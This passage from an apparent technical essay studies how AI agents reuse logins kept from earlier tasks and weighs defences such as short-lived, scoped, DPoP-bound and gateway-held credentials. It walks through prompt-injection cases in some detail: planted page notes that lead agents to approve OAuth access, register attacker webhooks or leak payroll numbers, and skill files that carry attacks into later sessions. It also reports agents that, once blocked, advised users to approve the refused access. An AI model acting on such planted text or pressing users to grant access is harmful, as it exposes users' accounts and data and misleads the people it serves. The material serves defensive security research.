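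4. Cline creates the rule again. The mail service still has the real mailbox active, so the rule goes there and starts forwarding real mail.

The login was genuine throughout, and the user had authorized a forwarding rule for the test mailbox. But the request didn't name a mailbox, so the mail service used the one from its own login session. Wu and colleagues built the mail service for the experiment, so we don't know how many commercial services behave this way. A service that required the mailbox's name in every request would have applied the rule to the test mailbox.

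Restoring a checkpoint can also leave behind a credential that nobody knows about. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, an agent asks a cloud provider for a new key and fails before it records the key. After the restore, it requests and receives a second key and manages only that one. The first key still works but is not in the agent's records, so an administrator who revokes every key on the agent's list will miss it.

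Few researchers have worked on this. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offer a way to undo what an agent did based on bad state, and none of those they coded test such a method for tool actions whose authority has lapsed.

### Text on a page directs a login the agent kept

In one version of Tuesday's task, the line planted on the supplier's page is an instruction to confirm the bank account number in a form below it. When the assistant opens the payroll site, Monday's cookie brings up the user's payroll page instead of a login form. The assistant copies the number into the supplier's form, submits it and then writes a good summary.

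The payroll site's log shows the user looking at a record, which the user does often. Sending the number needed no authority because the form was public, but the assistant used the cookie to open the record. Without the cookie or a stored password, it would have reached a login page and had to ask its user for the payroll password in order to summarise a web page, and most people would want to know why.

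In that case the attacker gets one number. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested attacks that give the attacker lasting access. He built agents with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on browser-use, an open-source framework for controlling a browser, and ran them against his own web server in June 2026.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to summarize a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page describes the export as blocked until someone clears an access review, and recommends the "default positive option" in that review. The link leads to a consent page on another site, like the one in an OAuth login, where a single button gives an outside application access to the account. In the other, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The note in the guide supplies a webhook, a web address to which a service keeps sending an account's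 events.

Without a defence, the agents followed the note's suggestion in all 73 attack runs, 53 of which were approvals and 20 webhook registrations. With a harmless note in its place, the agents sent no such request in any of 92 runs. The consent page showed the word "privileged" in the requested access, and one version included an instruction to review the details first, but neither had any effect.

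Hossen then added an instruction to Haiku 4.5's prompt that only the user's task could authorize an approval and that page text was untrusted, but seven of ten attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only one in ten succeeded on another version of the pages, where addresses named each party's role and markup labelled the note as untrusted. The two versions differed in several ways, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but a developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have trusted the instruction far too much.

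A check at the service did work. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the task had named: the application and account to approve, or the webhook address to register. This list is the task's grant, G(t), for one kind of action. The agents were still fooled into sending the unwanted request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, but the service rejected all 103 requests. It accepted the request in all 73 runs whose task had asked for the action. In a further test, the task named one account and the page named a different one. Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the page's account in all five of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of its eight.

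These rates come from at most ten runs per combination, with one direct and visible note per scenario. On the labelled pages, a vaguer note in small print succeeded in four of ten runs with Haiku 4.5 and in none of ten with the older GPT-5.4. The server had no login step and treated the agent's browser as signed in, so the study doesn't measure how often a real service would ask for the password again before an approval. The check also received a correct list every time, but a real service would need a way to get one.

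Logging out on Monday evening is enough to stop the payroll attack. After an approval of this kind, however, the outside application has its own access, which remains even if the user logs the assistant out, clears the browser's data and closes the conversation. Blocking the request may not end the attack either. In 49 of the 53 approval attacks that the service stopped, the agent's final report advised the user to approve the access review.

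Hostile text saved in one session can also take effect in a later one. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks split across two sessions that are linked only by a saved file. The attacker controls two skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. In one case, the user first asks for a summary of customer support records, and the first skill leads the agent to add a pending action to the summary file, to upload a copy to another address. In the second session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to the support portal. The second skill has the agent carry out any pending actions, so the agent submits the summary and also uploads the copy to the other address.

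Liao and colleagues built 270 such cases from 30 pairs of ordinary office tasks and ran each with seven models, for a total of 1,890 runs. The intended harm occurred in 46.7% to 77.4% of runs, depending on the model, and it occurred through the saved file as planned in 35.6% to 61.1%. A GPT-5.4 judge decided what counted as success. In 53% of all runs the agent completed both the user's work and the attacker's, so a user who checked only that the job was done would have noticed nothing. The most effective files contained false facts, such as an open bug marked as resolved, and no instructions. The second session relied on those false facts.

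Controlling two cooperating skills gives an attacker a considerable advantage, and these rates would probably fall without the second skill. The study also does not cover logins. The second session began in a new container with a new home directory, so the project's files were kept but any browser profile or keyring was lost. On an ordinary computer, the files and the logins would all remain. A note saved in one session could then stay in a file until a later session had a login worth using, and the attacker would not need to know when that would happen.

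### Would the attacks work without the kept login?

Some of this looks like older problems. The payroll attack is a prompt injection, and a payroll login that opens every record has too broad a scope. Caching might be harmless if developers fixed both problems. One could test this by changing one thing at a time in each case.

| Case | No earlier login remains | The login covers only what its own task needed | The agent ignores hostile text |
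|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw clones Huang's private repository | Fails | Fails, unless the other task needed that repository | No change: the owner asked for it |
| Ben sees Anna's payroll figures | Fails | Exposes one record | No change: there is no hostile text |
| An employee reuses a spent approval | Fails | Fails if the approval names the customer | No change: the employee gave the order |
| A forwarding rule reaches the real mailbox | Still works: the task needs the login | Fails if each mailbox has its own login | Probably no change: the attacker supplied an error |
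| A payroll number goes to the supplier's form | Fails at the login page | Exposes one record at most | Fails |
| The agent approves an application during a summary | Fails at the login page | Fails if the login cannot approve applications | Fails |
| The agent registers a webhook during setup | Still works: the task needs the login | Still works unless the grant names the address | Fails, but the setup may fail too |
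| A saved file carries an attack into a new session | Still works: it needs only the file | Depends on the case | Fails for instructions, perhaps not for false facts |

Two entries in the first column rest on experiments. Huang's clone failed while the editor's login was absent, and the service with a list of used tokens rejected every approval that had already been used. The other entries are inferences from how each attack works. In one of the two scenarios in Hossen's study, the task is summarising a page, which doesn't require a login at the service where the approval takes place. In the other, the task is setting up a billing pipeline, which does require a login at the service with the webhook settings. A fresh login for that task would have worked just as well for the attacker.

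The objection therefore holds for the mailbox, the webhook and the saved file, where clearing old logins would have achieved nothing. Removing the login would have prevented the other five cases. Three of those five involve no hostile text, so even a model immune to prompt injection would have acted the same way.

Narrower scopes help in most rows, but permissions still accumulate. Each of the ten tasks at the start of this section was granted only the three permissions it needed, yet the tenth ran with 27 extra. "Too broad" is also hard to define for an account that serves several purposes. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, considers agents on supercomputers that many research groups share. A researcher who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent has to read the job's log, where an attacker has planted instructions.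 Following them, the agent reads project B's files or starts an unrelated job that uses up the researcher's computing allowance.

Li calls this a hijacked authorized agent, because the account is allowed to run every command the agent runs. The researcher needs access to both projects, so the account was set up correctly, but its access is too broad for this task. Among the usual controls Li reviews, the login system confirms who the user is, file permissions confirm what the account may open, and the job scheduler's records attribute the computing time to the account, but none of them records that the work was supposed to concern project A. Li's position paper contains no measurements. Logging out daily would not fix the problem it describes unless the next login was for project A alone.

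Success in preventing prompt injection has so far depended heavily on the model and on the wording of the attack, as the difference between Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on the mismatched account suggests. As long as some injections succeed, the damage they can do depends on which logins the agent can use.

### Benchmarks that clear everything between tasks

Most published measurements of agent security could not have detected authority that an agent kept from an earlier task. Siu and colleagues note that current benchmarks typically reset the agent's context between tasks, which hides any violation that spans two sessions. A benchmark that also starts each task with an empty browser and new test accounts removes every earlier login, so whether an agent logs out after its tasks would not affect its score.

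Researchers need the reset because, if one run could affect the next, nobody could repeat a result or tell which change had caused it. Hossen started a new server for every run so that each would begin from the same pages. Even Liao and colleagues, who studied what passes between sessions, carried over only the files.

Some newer proposals come closer. Ding and colleagues have drafted an evaluation protocol that scores both the quality of an agent's answers and how it changes and repairs its stored state. They have tried it in a small pilot. Li is developing TaskBound, a supercomputing benchmark in which every task has an explicit policy on what the agent may touch.

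A direct test of retained authority would run two tasks in a row on the same machine without a reset, with the first task requiring a login. After the second task began, the tester would send a fixed list of requests through the agent's browser and tools, count how many the services accepted, and compare that number with how many the second task was authorized to make. The result would not depend on whether the model misbehaved during the test. In the payroll example, a request for any employee's record would succeed on Tuesday morning, before the assistant had read any of the supplier's page.

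## Credentials limited to one task

A cookie that an agent gets during a payroll task on Monday still works on Tuesday because nothing in it refers to that task. The issuer can limit a credential by setting how long it lasts, what it allows, which task it names and which key its sender must hold.

| Limit | Reuse it prevents | Reuse it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Any use after the expiry time | Any use before then, in any task |
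| Scope | Actions and resources outside the list | The listed actions, in later tasks and any number of times |
| Named task | Use for another task, if the service knows which task a request belongs to | Use under the old task's name, if the service doesn't know that the task is over |
| Bound key | Use by someone who copied the token but not the key | Use by the agent that kept both |

### Expiry and the number of live tokens

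Suppose an agent starts six tasks an hour and receives a new token for each. In a steady state, the average number of live tokens, N, is the rate of issue λ multiplied by the lifetime L:

N = λ × L

With one-hour tokens, N is 6 × 1 = 6, so a typical task runs with its own token and about five from earlier tasks. With five-minute tokens, N is 6 × 5/60 = 0.5. Expiry therefore limits the permissions that would otherwise keep accumulating.

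Tokens can overlap even when the average number valid at a time is below one. If tasks start exactly ten minutes apart, each five-minute token expires before the next task begins. If they start at random times at the same average rate, the chance that a task begins within five minutes of the previous one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. One-minute tokens would reduce this to about 10%, but few tasks finish in a minute.

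Short token lifetimes also interrupt long tasks. A twenty-minute task with five-minute access tokens needs a new token at minutes 5, 10 and 15. If the agent gets these with a stored refresh token instead of asking its user, it can keep getting new ones until the refresh token expires. An agent that runs six tasks an hour, each with a refresh token that lasts a day, would have 6 × 24 = 144 valid refresh tokens at once, however short the access tokens' lifetimes are.

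Expiry alone can separate tasks only if each token lasts until its task ends and expires before the next one starts. When one task immediately follows another, the issuer would have to know in advance exactly how long the first will take. No token lifetime can separate tasks that run at the same time. Short lifetimes still help because they limit what a thief or a forgotten agent can do.

### What a scope can and cannot express

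Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools for this, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026). If the user connected it with an older type of GitHub token that has the broad "repo" scope, it can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The paper cites a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack.

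GitHub already offers narrower tokens, including application tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. But scopes still leave out details such as the recipient of an email. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob but can only grant it permission to make transfers in general.

An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets OAuth carry such details. But they must be known when the user gives permission, and Sharma and colleagues point out that "a quarter of my Citi balance" is not yet a number then. Even with an exact scope, an agent permitted to pay Bob $100 could pay him again in its next task unless something counts the payments.

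### Putting the task in the token

Some designs write the task, or something close to it, into the token. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a signed token that records the agent, the action, the resource, the declared intent, the session, an expiry time and the number of calls it allows. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify these claims without contacting the issuer. The gateway must still look up whether the token has been revoked and how many calls remain. If one agent passes its authority to another, the new token must keep the same action and resource, and cannot allow more calls or expire later than the original.

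*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a similar addition to the tokens that services pass along during a single transaction. When work moves from one agent to another, a token service issues a replacement that updates the information about the agent but keeps the identities recorded at the start of the transaction. The proposal is an Internet-Draft from May 2026, not a standard.

A signature proves that nobody has altered the task's name, not that a request belongs to that task. Suppose Monday's payroll token names the task of correcting one record and lasts until Wednesday. If the agent attaches it to a request on Tuesday, the token is still genuine, unexpired and unaltered. The payroll site can refuse the request only if it knows that Monday's task is over or that the request comes from a different task. The agent is a poor source for either fact, because a mistaken or manipulated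 agent could supply the old name.

### Proof of possession, step by step

Lifetime, scope and task names all leave a bearer token usable by anyone who copies it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a way to bind a token to a key. The assistant that reads its user's calendar would use it as follows:

1. The assistant generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key to itself and can show the public key to anyone.
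2. It sends its authorization code to the authorization server with a proof. The proof is a short message, signed with the private key, that contains the public key, a unique identifier, the time, and the method and web address of the request.
3. The server verifies the proof and issues an access token bound to the public key, for instance by putting a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key in the token.
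4. To read the calendar, the assistant signs a new proof for that request. This proof also contains a hash of the access token.
5. The calendar service checks the signature, the method, the address, the time and the token's hash. It also checks that the key in the proof is the one bound to the token. If any check fails, it refuses the request.
6. When the access token expires, the assistant sends its refresh token with another new proof. If the assistant has no client credential of its own, the server requires the same key as before.

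A thief who finds the access token in a log cannot complete step 4. Copying an entire request with its proof gains the thief little, because the proof works for only one method and address and soon expires. The service can also record the identifiers it has seen and reject repeats. The proof does not cover the body of the request unless an extension adds it, so the proofs for two payments of different amounts sent to the same address would need to differ only in their identifiers and times.

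None of this stops the assistant from using its own old token. Its software stored Monday's token and the private key so that it could keep working. On Tuesday the assistant signs a new proof with Tuesday's time, and every check in step 5 succeeds. The key also lets it renew the token.

Fett and colleagues state that a DPoP proof is not by itself an access control mechanism. They also say that DPoP cannot address hostile code that runs inside a web application and uses the application's key to sign requests. An agent that obeys a planted instruction poses much the same threat. Keeping the key in protected hardware would prevent the agent from copying it, but the agent could still use the hardware to sign requests.

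A builder could use DPoP to separate tasks by creating a new key for each task and destroying it at the end. Access tokens bound to that key would then become unusable before they expired, without anyone having to contact the services that accept them. But when a client has its own credential, the server ties the refresh token to that credential and not to the DPoP key, so the refresh token would still work. An agent could also sign proofs with future dates while it had the key, though servers can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that they supply. Something other than the agent would need to destroy the key, or the builder would again be relying on the agent's good behaviour.

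### Testing the same request with four kinds of authorization

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested scope and proof of possession separately. Five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, worked through 128 handwritten scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each scenario, the model fetched content that contained a planted instruction and then chose its next request. The test software saved that request and submitted it under four conditions, restoring the same starting state each time:

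- a broad bearer token with no limit on actions or resources
- a token that listed the permitted actions and resources
- a token with the same list, plus DPoP
- the same limits applied by Open Policy Agent, a separate program that evaluates access rules.

The request was identical each time, so any difference in the outcome came from the authorization, not from a change in the model's behaviour.

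After reading the planted text, the models chose 2,054 requests that fell outside their tasks. With the broad token, the services carried out 1,649 of them, and the rest failed for other reasons. This was between 8.9% and 37.8% of each model's valid decisions. Under the other three conditions, the services carried out none of the requests.

The broad token failed even though it was signed, had an expiry time and named the task. Naming the task does little when the service has no list of what the task allows. DPoP did not change the result because every request came from the agent that held the key. In separate checks, DPoP did reject a stolen token presented without its key, which is what it is designed to do.

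None of the three limited conditions denied any of the 2,463 permitted requests that the models made after reading the planted text. That is a good result for enforcement, but an expected one, because Hagverdiyev had supplied the permissions for every task in advance, knowing which ones each task needed. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and condition. Hagverdiyev did not check whether they then completed the user's task correctly.

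A smaller test used six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. The benchmark's scorer flagged 11 of 24 attacked runs with broad permissions and none of 24 with limited ones. The comparison is weak because only five of the runs with broad permissions and six of those with limited ones completed the user's task. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice under a fixed scope that allowed the payment but did not limit how often the agent could make it.

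### Deriving permission from the words of the task

Someone has to write the list that Hagverdiyev's tokens contained. Sharma and colleagues have each service work out its own part of it from the user's request. In their system, PAuth, a user might ask an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is above $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot change it, and the text goes to both banks.
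2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software extracts from it the calls that the bank should expect, with the conditions and calculations behind them.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed message.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and includes Citi's message. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that $1,200 is above the limit and calculates a quarter of it. The amounts match, so Chase makes the payment.

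If the agent asks Chase to pay $301, or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user to approve that specific payment. Tuesday's request to summarise a supplier's page does not call for payroll access, so a payroll site that used PAuth would ask the user before showing any record, even if the agent still had Monday's login.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that departed from them by changing amounts or recipients, using tools the task did not need, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. With the tasks in their original wording, 71 ran without interruption and 29 led to a request for approval. One of those 29 told the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and to look up her details in a message. The researchers rewrote it to include her name, address and channels. After they clarified the tasks in this way, all 100 ran without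 interruption.

In this study, a "blocked" action triggers a question to the user, so the final protection depends on the user's answer. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. A precise question about a $301 payment is easier to answer well than a vague one about account access, but the study did not test how users respond.

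Every participating service must also run a language model and see the text of the task, including parts the user might prefer to keep private. In the tests, the models cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task on average. If a model misreads a task, the likely result is an unnecessary question, because a harmful call would have to match the mistaken rule exactly. Errors may be more common in ordinary use, because all the test tasks had the tools they needed and most were clearly worded.

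Sharma and colleagues write that PAuth leaves no permission behind once a task is complete, but they acknowledge that it authorizes an agent and not a particular session. If a service does not keep sessions apart, it could accept an approved call that the agent replays from an earlier session. The assistant might then be able to repeat Monday's payroll correction on Tuesday, although it could not use that approval to open a different record.

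### Predicting permissions before the task starts

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a method that a company could use to limit an agent's permissions before giving it any credentials. Each department has a fixed limit on the permissions its agents may receive. A small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending external email. The method keeps only the predicted permissions that are within the department's limit, then applies a set of rules to remove dangerous combinations.

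Noyan trained the model on 500 synthetic tasks for an invented company and tested it on another 100. Compared with granting all 15 permissions every time, the department limits removed 27.9% of the authority, weighted by risk. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. The measure also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

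With the model and department limits together, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be roughly 16% to 32%. Without the department limits, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model that received six examples, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. The small model granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks at the same settings.

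Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they needed, and average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) should be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. The combination rules had no effect when used with the small model. When Noyan applied them to the department limits alone, they reduced the authority of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

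Some of the permissions are as broad as the payroll login, so better predictions would not remove all the excess access. In Noyan's results, permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess that remained. An attacker who could influence the task description might also get the model to grant more permissions, but the study tested only harmless tasks and does not measure how often that would work.

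### When nobody knows what the task will need

The 29 interrupted tasks in one study and the 23 under-supplied ones in the other support the objection that people often don't know what a task requires until it is under way. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing software build. The agent has to read the code before anyone can tell which file is wrong, and the fault may be in another repository. A scope fixed at the start will either stop the agent or include a lot of access it never uses.

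PAuth can handle part of this, because it can authorize a calculation before anyone knows the result. In one test task, the agent had to refund $10 that a friend had just sent. The agent had to look up the friend's name, so the bank's rule allowed exactly $10 to whoever had sent the matching payment. This works when the steps are clear and only a value is missing, but in debugging the steps are unknown.

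Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which the agent's authority grows and shrinks as it works. The agent starts with a small baseline and can temporarily borrow more permissions within limits set by its owner, though some combinations remain forbidden. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use before choosing, and can return permissions early to use less. A credential issuer outside the agent enforces the limits, so they hold even if the agent ignores this information.

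The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration in their example. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s grows as the session approaches the forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and an external or state-changing channel. It is 1.5 when the session has had one of these, and 3 when it has had two. The issuer refuses the third at any price. What the session has been exposed to still counts after a permission ends, because the agent may remember what it read.

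In the example, the agent with the failing build has already had access to public issues, which are untrusted input. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository adds an external channel. An agent that reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six and returns everything, uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Taking both permissions for twenty minutes at the start would use 240 units and leave write access available for more than three times as long.

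They also work through an attack in which a planted instruction tells an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories, one each minute, each using more of its budget than the last. The remaining budget can't cover a ninth, so the issuer asks the owner about it and adds later requests to the same question. The issuer refuses to let the agent publish anything, and when the budget runs out, it withdraws all eight permissions. The agent has still had read access to each repository for between 11 and 18 minutes.

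These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. Nobody has yet shown that agents would respond sensibly to the prices. In a benchmark the paper cites, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. The guarantees also hold only if every route to a service passes through the issuer. A password forgotten in a file or a login inherited from an editor would let an agent bypass it.

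The borrowed permissions end when their time or the budget runs out or when the agent returns them, not automatically when the task ends. In the example, read access can last up to 60 minutes and write access up to 20. An agent that finishes early without returning its permissions can therefore start its next task with them still active, unless the issuer learns that the first task is over and withdraws them.

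## A gateway that holds the credentials

Lifetimes, scopes and bound keys all limit a credential that the agent itself keeps. A company can also avoid giving the agent any credential that the outside service would accept, by putting a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. In a technique called credential injection, the gateway keeps the real credential and adds it to each request after the request leaves the agent.

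### One request through the gateway

Suppose the payroll site has an API, and the company makes its assistant send every call to that API through a gateway. The user connected their payroll account some weeks ago and now asks for a correction to one record:

1. The assistant sends the correction to the gateway, along with a token from the company's own login system. The token identifies the user, but the payroll site would not accept it.
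2. The gateway verifies the token's signature and reads the user's identity from it.
3. The gateway checks its policy, which might let this user correct records but not start a payment run.
4. The gateway looks up the user's payroll token and adds it to the request.
5. The gateway forwards the request to the payroll site, which treats it as an ordinary call from the user.
6. The gateway passes the site's response back to the assistant. The response does not include the payroll token.

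Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, describes this pattern in agentgateway, an open-source gateway with a commercial edition from Solo.io. He slightly overstates the protection when he writes that nothing on the agent's side of the connection is worth stealing, because the company token in step 1 is also a credential. Unless the gateway requires something more, anyone who copied that token could send requests through the gateway as the user until it expired. Those requests would still have to pass the gateway's policy, and the thief could not take the payroll token and use it elsewhere.

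A gateway that holds the credentials greatly reduces ordinary leaks. The coding assistant that sent a whole environment file to an outside AI service in ten sessions could not have sent a token that only the gateway held, and the token could not have appeared in the agent's notes or transcripts.

### The first call to a new service

Some services accept a token that the gateway obtains on demand by exchanging the user's company token. Many do not. GitHub, for example, wants its own token, which it issues after the user consents in a browser, so the gateway has to get the token once and then keep it. Solo.io's documentation page *About elicitations* sets out what happens when an assistant first calls such a service:

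1. The assistant sends its request with the company token, as usual.
2. The gateway asks its token service for a token stored under this user and this resource. The token service finds none and records a pending authorization.
3. The gateway holds back the request and returns an error containing a link.
4. The user opens the link in a browser and agrees on the service's consent page.
5. The token service completes the usual OAuth exchange and stores the access token under the user's identity and the resource.
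6. The assistant repeats its request. This time the gateway finds the token, adds it and forwards the call.

Only the user whose request started this process can complete it. Even an administrator cannot, because the consent page requires that user's browser session. This restriction protects the user as long as a person is operating the browser. Hossen's agents approved a consent page because a note on another page recommended it, and an assistant that controls its user's browser might similarly open the gateway's link and approve the page.

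A newer method removes the consent page. Agentgateway's *Cross App Access (ID-JAG)* explains that the gateway can call a service as the user without a separate login there. The company's login system vouches for the user under rules that an administrator sets. Posta points out that both the login system and the service must support the method, and so far few do. The method also produces an access token, which the gateway must keep to avoid repeating the exchange on every call.

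### The Credential Broker for Agents draft

The fullest public design for such a system is Hartman's *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (2026). Hartman, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published it in March as an individual Internet-Draft. It has no formal standing at the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's standards. Such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and this one was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. In late August the IETF's register listed only the original version, and no renewal seems to have followed. Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026) is a later individual draft on a similar subject.

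Hartman's broker can give an agent access in three ways:

| Model | What the agent receives | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The service's response, but no credential for the service | Every call takes two network hops. If the proxy fails, so does access to every service behind it. The proxy must understand each service's request format. |
| Short-lived token | A narrow token that lasts seconds or minutes | The agent holds a working credential for that time. The service must support such tokens, and its options determine how narrow they can be. |
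| Scheduled revocation | The real long-lived credential, which the broker later revokes | The agent has full access in the meantime. If the revocation fails, the credential keeps working. |

He recommends short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them, the proxy as a fallback, and scheduled revocation only for old services with no alternative. The tokens cannot be renewed, so the agent has to apply again when one expires and never holds anything like a refresh token.

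The broker itself has two parts. A policy decision point approves or refuses requests and has no access to any secret. A credential delivery point fetches the secrets and issues tokens, but only when it receives a signed approval. An attacker who controls the first can approve requests without seeing a password, and an attacker who controls the second cannot approve requests. (Hartman still rates a break-in at the delivery point as the most serious threat to the design.)

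To get a token, the agent submits a signed task request. In Hartman's example, an agent needs a token to post a message in the #engineering channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. The request identifies the agent and specifies the service, action, channel, scope and a lifetime of 60 seconds. A separate justification field contains a reference to the user's instruction and the description "Post weekly standup summary".

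The decision point must ignore the justification text because, Hartman argues, a hijacked agent could write whatever was most likely to win approval. The decision is based on the agent's identity, the policy for the requested action, and the agent's usual behaviour. Low-risk requests pass automatically. A person has to approve moderately risky ones, and the broker refuses them if nobody answers within a time limit, which is five minutes by default. High-risk requests also need a second authentication factor from the approver.

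Hartman claims that the rule leaves no risk from dishonest justifications, but this holds only for automatic approvals. A person reviewing a moderately risky request sees the agent's justification next to the requested action, so a manipulated agent can still persuade them with a dishonest one. Hossen's agents often advised their users to approve access that the service had just refused.

The rule also makes it harder to keep tasks separate. The reference to the user's instruction is part of the justification, which Hartman reserves for investigations after an incident. The decision point can therefore identify the agent and what it is requesting, but has no reliable account of the task. Hartman suggests monitoring for requests that do not match the agent's task, but does not explain how the monitor would determine what the task is.

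In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman gives the example of an agent that reads server metrics, queries a database, opens a ticket when something looks wrong and alerts a team on Slack. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived credentials at once. With a broker, an attacker who strikes after the first approval finds a read-only metrics token that expires within a minute, and Hartman concludes that the attacker cannot move on to the other three services.

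That is true of an attacker who copies the token and leaves. But an attacker who keeps control of the agent through a planted instruction could make it request the next token, and the broker would probably issue it, since the agent normally uses all four services.

### Short-lived tokens or a proxy

Posta thinks Hartman's recommendation is backward for most companies today and that the proxy should come first. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because Solo.io's product uses the proxy model and he writes about it as "we". He argues mainly that few services check DPoP's proofs of possession, which Hartman relies on to make stolen tokens useless. According to Posta, GitHub's personal tokens, API keys and the great majority of tokens from online business software have no such check. A short-lived token for one of these services sits in the memory of a program that reads text from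 strangers, and anyone who copies the token can use it.

Posta gives no count of services, and the others who agree with him also sell related products. WorkOS makes the same point about a token that is in the agent's context alongside a stranger's comment. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as companies that already inject credentials outside the agent. Their use of this method is better evidence than the vendors' arguments, though it shows only that the proxy is practical.

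Short-lived tokens have the advantage that the service enforces the limits itself. Red Hat's *The last mile* recommends leaving as much enforcement as possible to the target service, because that reduces what else a company has to trust. It cites Amazon's cloud, where session policies limit what a temporary credential can do. The agent also calls the service directly, so no proxy slows it down.

The two positions are closer than they look. Under Hartman's rules, a service that can't check DPoP proofs belongs behind the proxy, which checks the proof and then adds the real credential. If Posta is right that few services check them, a company that followed the draft closely would use the proxy for most services. However, Hartman's minimum version leaves DPoP for a later stage, so a company that implemented only that version would give its agents plain bearer tokens.

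Given current support for DPoP, Posta has the stronger argument about theft. But both men are mainly trying to stop credentials from leaking, and an agent can also misuse a credential that hasn't leaked.

### The token store has no record of the task

In the second part of his series, Posta writes of the tokens, "We just moved them." He is worried about an attacker who breaks into the store. Moving the tokens matters just as much for keeping tasks separate.

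Agentgateway stores each token under the user's identity and the resource. *About elicitations* lists among the product's security principles that tokens belong to the user, "not to a session". When a request arrives, the gateway looks for a token under that user and resource, which stay the same from one task to the next.

Suppose the user connected payroll for Monday's correction, and on Tuesday the assistant follows the instructions planted on the supplier's page. The company token is valid, the policy lets this user read payroll records, and the store has the user's payroll token, so the gateway adds it to the request and the attack works as before. A search of the assistant's files and memory would find no payroll credential at any point.

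This can be written in the notation used for task separation. Let r₁ to rₙ be the services that user u has connected so far, A(u, r) what the stored token for service r allows, and P(u) what the gateway's policy allows this user. If the policy looks only at the user and the request, the authority usable through the gateway during task t is

C(t) = P(u) ∩ (A(u, r₁) ∪ … ∪ A(u, rₙ))

No term on the right-hand side depends on the task, so the gateway enforces the same limit whether the user wants a payroll correction or a summary of a web page. The union grows whenever the user connects another service. A strict policy makes P(u) smaller, but it still has to allow everything that any of the user's tasks might need.

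A gateway makes retained access harder to clear in one respect. Without a gateway, a developer could clear it by starting each task in a new container with an empty browser profile, and the assistant would reach a login page. A gateway stores the credentials outside the container, so an assistant in a new container has the old access as soon as it identifies its user.

The store's own ways of removing tokens do not help much. Its default database loses every token when the controller restarts, which logs everyone out, but any serious deployment would use a database that keeps them. A clean-up job can delete tokens 30 days after they expire, but it is off by default. Even when it is on, it never removes a token in active use, because each refresh sets a new expiry time.

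Storing tokens by user solves the problem of Anna and Ben, who shared an assistant in a chat channel, provided the assistant sends each person's own company token with their question. When Ben asks about payroll, the gateway searches under his name, finds no payroll token and returns a link to a consent page that he cannot get past without a payroll account. If the assistant identifies itself as Anna all day, the gateway will use her tokens for Ben's questions too.

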